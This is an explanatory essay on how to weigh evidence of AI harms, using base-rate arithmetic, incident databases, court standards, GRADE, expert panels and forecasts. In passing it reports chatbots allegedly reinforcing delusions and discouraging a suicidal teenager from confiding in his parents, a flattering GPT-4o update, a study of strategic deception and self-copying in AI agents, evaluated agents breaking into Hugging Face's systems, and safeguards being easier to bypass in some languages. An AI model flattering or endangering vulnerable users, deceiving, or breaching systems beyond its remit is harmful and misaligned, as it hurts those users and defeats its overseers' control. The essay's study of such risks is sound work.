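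If the transcripts are authentic, they establish what the chatbot wrote, which is more than most case reports can do. They don't establish what Raine would have done without it. Suicide usually has several causes and occurred long before chatbots existed, whereas Williams was not about to be arrested before the false facial recognition match.

Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient stop the drug and see whether the symptom fades. Sometimes the symptom returns when the patient takes the drug again. Delusions that fade when a person stops using a chatbot and return when he resumes would be much better evidence of harm than delusions that merely began while he was using one. This test is impossible for suicides, and an earlier illness makes its results harder to interpret. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder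 who says that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had. Bipolar disorder comes in episodes, so his condition could have worsened and improved on its own.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million in October 2025. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect at all and that its users die at the world rate. The expected number of suicides among them in a year is

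800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000,

or about 1,400 a week. Most of these people would have used ChatGPT within days of their death, simply because they used it every week. Suppose further that one in twenty had talked to it about suicide, a figure invented for illustration. That would give 3,600 deaths a year, about 70 a week, each with a distressing transcript, from a product that made no difference.

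The same calculation applies to delusions. Roughly 27 in 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder each year, so about 216,000 of 800 million users would develop one even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have told a chatbot about their suspicions in the preceding weeks.

Known cases are far fewer than these totals, but only a minority of families ever read the chat history, and fewer still go to a lawyer or a journalist. The number of reported cases is therefore almost no evidence of whether chatbots add to the total.

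A real effect could easily go unnoticed in numbers this large. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause 720 deaths a year, but suicide rates vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons. ChatGPT could also prevent deaths, but when a chatbot persuades someone to phone a friend, there is no case report. If it caused 720 deaths and prevented 720, the net effect on the population would be zero, even though 720 families could truthfully say that it had caused a death.

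Even if a death followed chatbot use by coincidence, that doesn't excuse what the chatbot wrote. A developer that learns its chatbot discouraged a suicidal teenager from talking to his parents has a defect to fix, whatever the statistics show about chatbot use and suicide.

### Which comparison would reveal an excess

To find out whether cases are more common than expected, researchers have to compare rates. Comparing users with non-users is the easiest method but the least convincing, partly because people who are already lonely or desperate may turn to chatbots. Following the same people over time removes fixed differences between them, such as age, but a person may still have got worse before starting to use a chatbot heavily.

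A staged release would give better evidence. Developers often give a new version of a model to some users before others, and they could choose those users at random. If 400 million people used each version for a year, about 36,000 in each group would die by suicide, and the two totals would typically differ by around 270 by chance alone. A version that raised the risk by 1% would add 360 deaths, too few to distinguish confidently from chance. Suicide attempts are perhaps 20 times as common as deaths, so the same 1% increase would add about 7,200 attempts, against a chance difference of around 1,200. Researchers could detect that increase, but only by linking company records to hospital records, which raises privacy problems.

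In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model excessively flattering. Researchers could treat this as a natural experiment and compare hospital admissions before, during and after the update, though a few days is a very short period for studying rare outcomes.

The evidence since the first case reports consists of company estimates, health records and small trials, each with a different gap. It doesn't yet include a comparison of this size.

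OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Health services can use the figures to see how many people in crisis are talking to a chatbot, but without a comparison group the figures can't show that the chatbot caused any of the crises. Schizophrenia alone affects around 0.3% of the world's population, so one would expect some people with the condition to appear in the logs.

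Rare events are also hard to count. If a detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, false alarms would make up 0.1% of users, more than the whole 0.07%. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such conversations can change the numbers a lot.

Health records have the advantage that a clinician has examined the patient. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. In a few dozen cases the notes described possible harm, most often worsening delusions. That is fewer than one patient in a thousand, but clinicians write about chatbots only when the subject comes up, and the search could not be used to estimate how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

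Trials can supply the missing comparison, but only for common outcomes. Fang and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but this is a correlation. The trial also could not measure the effect of having a chatbot, because every participant had one. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave some of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression improved more in the Therabot group. A general chatbot not designed for patients might do worse.

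Neither trial could have detected an effect on suicide. At the world suicide rate, about 0.007 deaths would be expected among 981 people over four weeks. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting even a doubling of the risk with 80% power would take about 260,000 people per group, followed for a year.

### Who decides what enters an incident database

Collecting many cases looks like a way round the limits of one. Two of the best-known collections work very differently.

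| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Press and other public reports that people submit or editors find | A feed that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm involving AI | Actual harm ("incident") or plausible future harm ("hazard") |
| Size | Entry number 1618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,000 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |

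The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly rich countries, explains its method in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A small language model filters out events that look unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one classifies each remaining event as an incident or a hazard. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry. The OECD does not verify the reports.

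An automated label can turn a cautious news story into a causal finding. In its explanation for one article, OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) states that ChatGPT's replies "seemingly" reinforced a man's delusions, "which contributed to" the killing. The word "seemingly" qualifies the first claim but not the second, and the event is recorded as harm that an AI system caused indirectly. Nobody had compared the man's illness with its likely course without the chatbot. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also listed a long Microsoft outage as an incident in November 2026, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused it.

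Human editors are more careful about wording, and most titles in the AI Incident Database contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". But the editors' choices still affect how many incidents are recorded. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that it gained 148 entries between May and July 2026. Fake videos around an election in Kosovo prompted him to work backwards through earlier coverage in the local press. Judging by the titles, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

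The dates are just as misleading if readers treat new entries as new harms. Of the 11 entries in that batch about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks, at least eight concern events from 2024 or 2025. The batch also includes the wrongful arrests of Kimberlee Williams in Maryland in 2021 and Robert Dillon in Florida in 2024, both allegedly after face-recognition errors. An analyst who sorted by entry number could mistake these arrests for 2026 events.

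Each entry adds one to an incident database's total, but entries differ enormously in size. One concerns a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. Another, the AI Incident Database's *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, covers what OpenAI estimates to be hundreds of thousands of people a week.

### Why counts follow press attention

Both collections depend on journalists, so they are more likely to include harms that make good stories. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams make up many of its new entries because they get heavy news coverage. A rental applicant rejected by an automated system may never learn that AI was involved, so the case may never reach a reporter.

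Companies know the most about their products' failures but contribute few reports to incident databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They removed duplicates and used language models to screen the OECD's entries for actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the team could match to their financial filings.

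Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, but their filings are least likely to cover the harms that matter most for claims about AI's effects on society. Researchers could check filings from before and after 1,901 incidents, and in half of these cases the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to things like the news supply or democratic processes. Google's changes to its search algorithm, for example, reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no matching risk.

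McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives a reason for companies' silence about AI incidents. He founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies would contribute to a shared record, as airlines do. But if a company writes an honest internal account of how its product hurt someone, that person's lawyers would ask a court to make the company hand it over. The aviation system works because people can report mistakes without fear of punishment. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a US federal database for AI modeled on aviation's. Its main argument is that insurers can't price AI risks without knowing how often losses occur and how large they are.

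*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes counts of 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and concludes that companies are deploying AI faster than anybody can assure its safety. The conclusion may be right, but these totals can't show it, because AI use and the number of journalists writing about AI also grew over the same period.

Dividing a count of lawsuits or incidents by a measure of AI activity can turn a rising trend into a falling one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares lawsuits over leading AI models with what businesses spend on access to those models. Lawsuits roughly tripled from 2023 while spending grew 25-fold, so lawsuits per dollar fell to about 12% of their starting level. This doesn't prove that AI became safer, because many suits come from consumers, whose use the spending figure omits, and a suit can follow the injury by years. The OECD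 similarly reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share depends on the amount of AI news as well as the amount of harm. By contrast, Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) leads with a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so almost any later count would produce a large percentage increase.

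Insurers have started to read these lists as a record of losses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) covers a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. The study shows where harm is appearing first. Companies that only deploy AI, which are brokers' main clients, rarely appear in it. An insurer's ordinary loss history also includes the number of policies that produced no claim. Without that number, insurers can't tell whether a type of company is missing because it is safe, because few such companies use AI yet, or because its victims haven't sued.

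Court opinions and incident databases cover different mixes of AI-related problems. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions with entries in the AI Incident Database. Discrimination made up 14.88% of the incidents, but only 4.69% of the opinions dealt with similar subjects. Failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for over a quarter of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. A case reaches a written opinion only if somebody can identify a defendant, afford a lawyer and pursue the case until a judge rules.

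The individual cases in a database are still useful. Engineers can look up failures to avoid repeating them, and researchers can find harms that no one had thought to test for. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws lessons from incidents about how harm comes about, a purpose that suits incident reports far better than counting does.

### Proof in court and proof in science

In a civil case, the person suing normally has to prove a claim on the balance of probabilities, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence. This means showing that the claim is more likely than not to be true. The customary scientific threshold of p < 0.05 instead limits how often a test finds an effect when there is none. A court also has to decide for one side or the other on the evidence it has, while scientists can leave a question open.

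Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether something can cause this kind of injury in people at all, from specific causation, whether it caused the claimant's injury. In Williams's case both are easy to establish. When a chatbot is blamed for a suicide, both are disputed, and a family can win on one and lose on the other.

When researchers have measured a relative risk, meaning the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people, courts can use it as a rough guide to specific causation. If the relative risk is RR, the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused is

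(RR − 1) ÷ RR.

The table applies this to the 72,000 suicides a year expected among 800 million users. The relative risks are hypothetical.

| Relative risk | Extra deaths a year | Chance that the chatbot caused a given user's death |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7,200 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 36,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 72,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 144,000 | 67% |

A family relying on statistics alone would need a relative risk above 2 to show that the product probably caused their relative's death. At a relative risk of 1.1, the product would cause 7,200 deaths a year, which a health ministry would call a catastrophe. Yet no family could show from the statistics that their relative's death was one of them. The calculation behind this threshold describes the average user, but a transcript in which a chatbot urges someone on can show that the product was far more likely than average to have caused that person's death. The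 calculation also ignores deaths that the product only brought forward.

Judges decide which experts a jury may hear. US federal judges follow a rule that developed from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. They ask whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is and whether scientists in the field accept it. State courts have their own versions. Federal courts have often refused to accept case reports alone as proof of general causation because, as the coincidence calculation shows, such cases can occur by chance. A psychiatrist who wants to testify that chatbots can induce psychosis would have a better chance of being allowed to if she could cite a study of psychosis rates.

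Courts, unlike researchers, can compel a company to hand over documents. A trial may therefore reveal internal studies, design decisions and chat logs, and these can be more informative than the verdict.

### An inquest, a verdict and a suit about the future

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017. Her father, Ian, had her phone, but the technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her last months, as Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* recounts. The data showed that of about 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

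In 2022 a coroner concluded that Molly Russell, who was 14, died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. An inquest finds facts but doesn't decide who is liable, and "more than minimal" is a low threshold. The finding is compatible with depression having been the larger cause, and with Molly having come to harm even without Instagram. It concerns only one death, but it rests on a careful look at what she saw online, in far more detail than any trial of feeds provides.

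In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social-media addiction and ordered them to pay damages. McGregor reports that roughly two thousand similar suits were waiting on the result. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but it gives both sides an idea of what such claims are worth. It is also consistent with the trials in which people who left Facebook felt only slightly better, because the jury considered one young woman's history, and an average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to some people. Because the verdict concerns specific causation, it doesn't prove that social media damaged a generation, which is a claim about a population that no jury was asked to decide.

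Lawsuits over chatbots have often ended or paused before a court ruled on causation. Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with personalities, settled a suit over a teenager's suicide, which left causation undecided. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another suit, in which a mother argues that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A complaint gives only one side's account, and ten complaints from the same law firm aren't ten independent observations, because the firm selects cases that fit its argument.

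In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The suit is mostly about harm that hasn't happened yet. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit also cites cyberattacks that AI systems have carried out, so the OECD monitor lists the lawsuit itself as an incident.

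American courts generally let a party use its opponent's own statements as evidence, and AI companies' statements could show that they knew of a danger. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real. An executive who says AI might be catastrophic is making a forecast without a case, rate or comparison to support it, and having an interest in saying the opposite doesn't make the executive's forecast more accurate. The statement does make it awkward for the company to argue in court that the risk is fanciful.

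### Fieldwork and testimony

Qualitative researchers, who interview people and observe them at work, object that studies of how often harms occur start too late. Somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can count it, and the people affected by a system often notice first. The researchers' argument is strongest for personalized products such as chatbots, which behave differently with each user. An average over a survey or laboratory sample can therefore miss a severe harm to a small group.

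Fussey and Murray (2019), of the University of Essex, watched London's Metropolitan Police try out live face recognition on six occasions. The software produced 42 matches, and the researchers could confirm that eight were correct. They also saw that officers tended to assume the system was right and to stop people before checking properly. A test of the software's accuracy would not have shown this weakness, which also led to Williams's arrest.

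Legislators also hear testimony directly. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. It describes prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and it calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. Testimony from a prisoner or a worker can establish that the law offers them no remedy, which was much of what the committee wanted to know, but not how many prisoners or workers are affected.

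Testimony about harm is subject to selection bias, because people who give evidence to a committee, join a support group or answer a researcher's advertisement about harm mostly believe that they were harmed. Suppose a product helps 90 people in 100, does nothing for nine and hurts one. Among ten million users it hurts 100,000, and a researcher could interview hundreds of them in good faith without meeting anybody it helped. Even if every interview were accurate, together they would give a badly wrong impression of the product's overall effect.

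Good fieldworkers answer that they are studying how the harm comes about, not estimating its rate, and that their sampling suits that question. They can strengthen this answer by looking for people who had the same exposure and came to no harm. Interviews with 20 people who became deluded after months of chatbot use would suggest some mechanisms. Interviews with 20 equally heavy users who didn't become deluded would show which of those mechanisms are common to both groups and so don't explain why only some users became deluded. Fussey and Murray avoided much of the problem by recording every match they saw instead of collecting complaints.

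Amy Orben, of the University of Cambridge, and Nathan Matias, of Cornell University, want to link testimony to slower kinds of research. Their article in *Science*, as summarized by the University of Cambridge, proposes registries where the public can report harm from digital technology, as people already report polluted rivers. They would also add information about AI to existing records, such as death registers, and require less evidence before testing remedies if a company withholds its data. Matias objects that people are told to mistrust their own experience for lack of evidence "when that evidence is not being compiled".

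Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, has taken up the idea of a "Bad if true" list. An early report of something serious would go on the list without confirmation, then move up, down or off it as evidence came in. This rightly treats a case report as a reason to investigate. But a registry open to the public would have the same selection problem as a newspaper, and a campaign or rival company could flood it with reports.

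Adding AI to death registers is the more promising half of the proposal, because those registers already include everybody who dies. If coroners recorded chatbot use in the same way for every suicide, and not only when a family raised it, researchers would have a count of cases that didn't depend on press coverage. They would still need to know how many similar people used chatbots and lived, which they could estimate by asking the same questions of a random sample of people of the same age and sex. Epidemiologists in the 1950s first linked smoking to lung cancer this way.

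## Expert reviews, forecasts and official standards

In a 1965 lecture, Austin Bradford Hill, one of the epidemiologists who linked smoking to lung cancer, explained how to judge whether an association is causal. He suggested asking whether the suspected cause came first, how strong the association is, whether different researchers find it in different places, whether more exposure brings more of the effect, and whether removing the exposure changes the outcome. He also gave some weight to whether the effect is specific to that cause, whether there is a plausible mechanism, whether the claim fits other established facts, and whether similar causes have similar effects. Hill didn't set a minimum number of these nine considerations that a claim had to meet.

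The evidence on smoking met most of these standards. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, so any hidden difference between the two groups would have had to be very large to explain the result. The associations in research on AI's effects are much weaker. For example, the payroll gap for young workers is 19%, which a modest difference between occupations could produce.

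### How GRADE works

Organisations that issue guidance regularly need a more routine procedure. The best-known one in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization uses for its guidelines. A panel first defines the question by specifying the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with, and the outcome. It then rates its certainty in the evidence about that outcome as high, moderate, low or very low.

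Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. The panel can lower the rating for five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained disagreement between studies, a mismatch between the studies and the question (indirectness), wide confidence intervals (imprecision), and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. The panel can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. A relative risk above 2 usually raises the rating by one level and a relative risk above 5 by two, which would take the smoking studies from low to high.

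The table applies these rules to studies described earlier. The ratings are illustrative, and another panel could reasonably differ by a level.

| Question | Start | Changes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a persuasive chatbot conversation shift opinions on a policy straight afterwards? | High | None | High |
| Did mid-2025 models help novices complete the Active Site laboratory tasks? | High | Down two for imprecision (nine successes among 153 people) | Low |
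| Do today's models help novices produce a virus? | High | Down two for imprecision, one for indirectness | Very low |
| Is AI reducing the employment of young workers in exposed jobs? | Low | Down one for disagreement between data sources | Very low |

The second and third rows use the same trial, but its rating changes because the question changes. A panel therefore can't grade a study until somebody has stated the estimand.

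Indirectness is a problem when the rules for drugs are applied to AI, because almost every study concerns a model that companies have since replaced. A strict panel would mark down nearly everything. If most claims were rated "very low", the scale would no longer separate a claim based on millions of payroll records from one based on a few anecdotes. A panel could vary the penalty according to how much the effect depends on the model version. The penalty should be heavy for laboratory uplift, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices in the Active Site study.

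The starting levels also favour the wrong design for some questions. If the question is what would happen if everyone used the system, a trial that recruits scattered individuals still starts with a high rating, while a comparison of whole countries starts with a low one, although it is closer to the question. The panel can mark the trial down for indirectness, but only if it notices the interference between people.

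Hill's considerations are easier to apply to AI because he wrote for cases where researchers have mostly observational evidence. On entry-level jobs, timing counts partly against AI as the cause, since job advertisements in exposed occupations peaked before ChatGPT's release. The dose pattern supports AI as the cause, because the gap is widest in the most exposed jobs. The findings are not consistent, given the Danish results. Specificity helps little with a technology that people use for almost everything, and analogies are too easy to find, since writers have compared AI to both electricity and nuclear weapons.

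### An attempt to grade AI evidence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) developed a scheme for grading evidence about a disputed risk. They applied it to 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI agents hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. Three of the researchers separately rated each study's construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether the test covers the whole capability) as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". They used the majority rating.

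A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as "speculative". Studies with mostly "caution" ratings counted as weak evidence, and those with mostly "reasonable" ratings counted as strong evidence, for or against the property depending on what they had found. The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible". The evidence on self-copying was "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting findings.

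The label "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Some labels depend heavily on how strictly the raters scored. Situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The 19 studies covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

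Uuk and colleagues add that the most dangerous properties may never get a high rating. Realistically testing whether an AI agent can spread across the internet would mean letting it try, which no responsible researcher would do. A low rating can therefore mean either that the danger is absent or that researchers could not safely test for it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The main expert report on AI risk, the *International AI Safety Report*, uses no such scale. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the team of more than 30 that wrote its second edition, published in February 2026. Subject experts review the early drafts. The full draft then goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior academics, and to representatives of civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft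 and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept.

The report's writers also have discretion over sources. Bommasani (2025), a member of the writing group, says in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that sources don't have to be peer reviewed. The writers judge a source's originality, its impact, and how open it is about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This lets them use company documents and recent preprints that a slower review would miss, though the second edition covers only evidence published before December 2025 and so excludes both of the large biology studies of February 2026. Because the writers don't publish their search terms or reasons for exclusion, readers can't tell why one preprint was included and another wasn't.

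The report uses ordinary words to show how certain its claims are. It describes manipulation with AI as "documented but not yet widespread", finds "some signs" of falling demand for early-career workers, and predicts that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". A reader can't tell whether that "likely" means 60% or 95%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. It rates confidence separately, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting, and when they can't, they use the standard terms to show the remaining uncertainty.

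The IPCC's scale would be hard to copy for AI risk. Climate scientists have decades of measurements and many models of the same quantity, whereas the evidence on emerging AI risks often consists of a few laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical arguments. GRADE has no starting level for a theoretical argument. The schedule also leaves less time for deliberation, since the first two editions appeared 13 months apart, while the IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years. The writers could still use a simpler system in which they rate each main finding and give the chief reason, such as "low, because no study has followed people for more than a month".

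### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026. The members wrote it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It covers a wider range of subjects than Bengio's report, including human rights, language and the environment, but leaves out military uses.

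Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they don't approve the findings of the UN's AI panel. The lack of government approval makes the panel faster but gives governments less reason to treat its conclusions as their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) calls the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility fragile, and warns that such institutions lose authority when they fail to keep it.

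The most useful part of the preliminary report lists subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. These include whether AI's effects on individual tasks will add up to economy-wide growth, what AI will do to jobs, how much it raises the risk of deliberately caused pandemics, and how conversations with it affect public knowledge and social cohesion.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is less cautious elsewhere. It compares the US payroll study, which it cites for a relative decline of about 15% among young workers, with the Danish study, which found effects near zero, and treats the gap as evidence that the same technology has different outcomes under different institutions. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the US study compared occupations, the Danish study compared chatbot adopters with non-adopters, and Denmark lost early-career jobs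 too. Institutions may matter, but a test would need the same comparison in both countries.

In September 2026 the panel announced its first shorter brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examines one incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, three conditions came together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel sensibly separates what this one case shows from what might happen later. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

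A second brief, on what countries need to benefit from AI, had come out by November 2026. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports that people can more easily bypass safety protections in some languages that have little training data. A safety result in English therefore may not hold in other languages, and the panel suggests that countries build tests with native speakers.

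Agreement between the two expert bodies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not fully independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and at least two other scientists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, advised on the first report and sit on the UN panel. Both bodies also describe the problem policymakers face as an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long.

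### Reviews that disagree

Expert reviews of the same subject can differ widely, as they have on social media and teenagers' mental health. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, compares publications by three US bodies from 2023 and 2024. The National Academies, which advise Congress, found that the research didn't show that social media affects the health of teenagers as a whole. The Surgeon General's office called for urgent action and stronger age limits. The American Psychological Association took a middle position and emphasized platform design.

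The three bodies cited 617 different journal articles, of which only four appeared in all three reports. The Surgeon General's report cited just 64 journal articles, so the four are about 6% of the most that all three could have shared. The reports cited similar kinds of study. Of the 355 articles about social media, 16.6% used a method that could plausibly support a causal claim. That share may be a little low, because it corresponds to 59 articles, close to the 62 that were experiments, so apparently few reviews that pool experiments were counted.

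The disagreement therefore came mostly from how the bodies used the research. Part of it is about whether harm or safety has to be proved before a government acts, rather than about the facts. The Surgeon General's office wrote that there was too little evidence to conclude that social media is "sufficiently safe". That is compatible with the National Academies' finding, because weak research can fail to show either harm or safety.

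Other differences come from mistakes. To support its claim that endless scrolling is particularly risky for young people, the American Psychological Association cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. About a fifth of the association's academic citations were to work by members of its own advisory panel. The Surgeon General's report cited research finding that self-harm content can make such behaviour seem normal, but left out the same research's finding that the content can also offer support and encourage people to seek treatment.

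One researcher did most of the chapter's coding of how the reports used evidence, and the results are examples rather than a full audit. Andrew Przybylski co-wrote both the chapter and a British review of the same question, so the two shouldn't count as independent.

The UK government commissioned the *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) from a group led by Amy Orben. The group systematically assessed seven earlier reviews and judged only one to be of high quality. Teenagers who spent more time on social media reported slightly worse mental health. Some longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, suggested that heavier use came before a decline in mental health. The group concluded that such studies can establish the order of events but can't confirm a cause without stronger methods. They can therefore meet Hill's consideration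 of timing but leave his other considerations open.

The British group also separated harm to individuals, such as sexual exploitation, which it said needs urgent attention, from the average effect on all young people. Much of the public argument mixes the two. A review of chatbots could make the same separation, using case reports and court records to study harm to individuals and comparisons of rates to study the average effect.

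Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski recommend six practices for reviewers: citing accurately, describing each study in enough detail, acknowledging limitations openly, considering contrary findings, matching their wording to the evidence, and explaining how they chose their sources. One of their easier suggestions to follow is that reviewers say in advance what evidence would change their conclusions. The UN panel could do this in one sentence for its claim about institutions and jobs.

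### Forecasts

No study can yet answer some questions, such as how AI agents will affect employment in 2028. Forecasts are the evidence of last resort in these cases. They are judgments, and their value depends on the forecaster's record with similar questions.

Researchers can measure that record. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If two people give an event chances of 10% and 60% and it happens, they score

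(1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16,

and the lower score is better. A forecast must be specific enough to score. Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That is honest about the uncertainty, but no outcome could count against it. The same report also includes more specific capability forecasts, which it developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

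Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies were at $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a best score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and models reached 94% by September.

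These results are a good reason to distrust a superforecaster's estimate of how capable AI will be next year, but a weaker reason to trust company leaders. Benchmark scores and revenue both rose with the same progress in AI, so someone who expected fast progress would have been right about many of these questions at once, and might do badly if progress slowed.

Forecasts have also overestimated AI's effects on people. Before the Active Site trial, experts and superforecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the core tasks, especially among those using AI. An official who raised every AI forecast in response to Todd's findings would have made this one less accurate. It makes more sense to track forecast accuracy separately for what AI can do, how many people use it, and what happens to them as a result, because accuracy on one may not carry over to the others.

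### What official texts require

Official guidance mostly sets standards for testing systems. In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks that a system be "demonstrated to be valid and reliable" before deployment, and that organisations document how far the results extend beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, issued draft practices for automated benchmarks in early 2026. The center asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, and to report statistical uncertainty, which most of the benchmark papers in the review by Bean and colleagues did not do.

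Britain's AI Security Institute publishes methods and software but doesn't set binding rules. Its free evaluation program, Inspect, lets other teams rerun tests in a common format, which makes results easier to reproduce but doesn't show whether a test measures the right thing.

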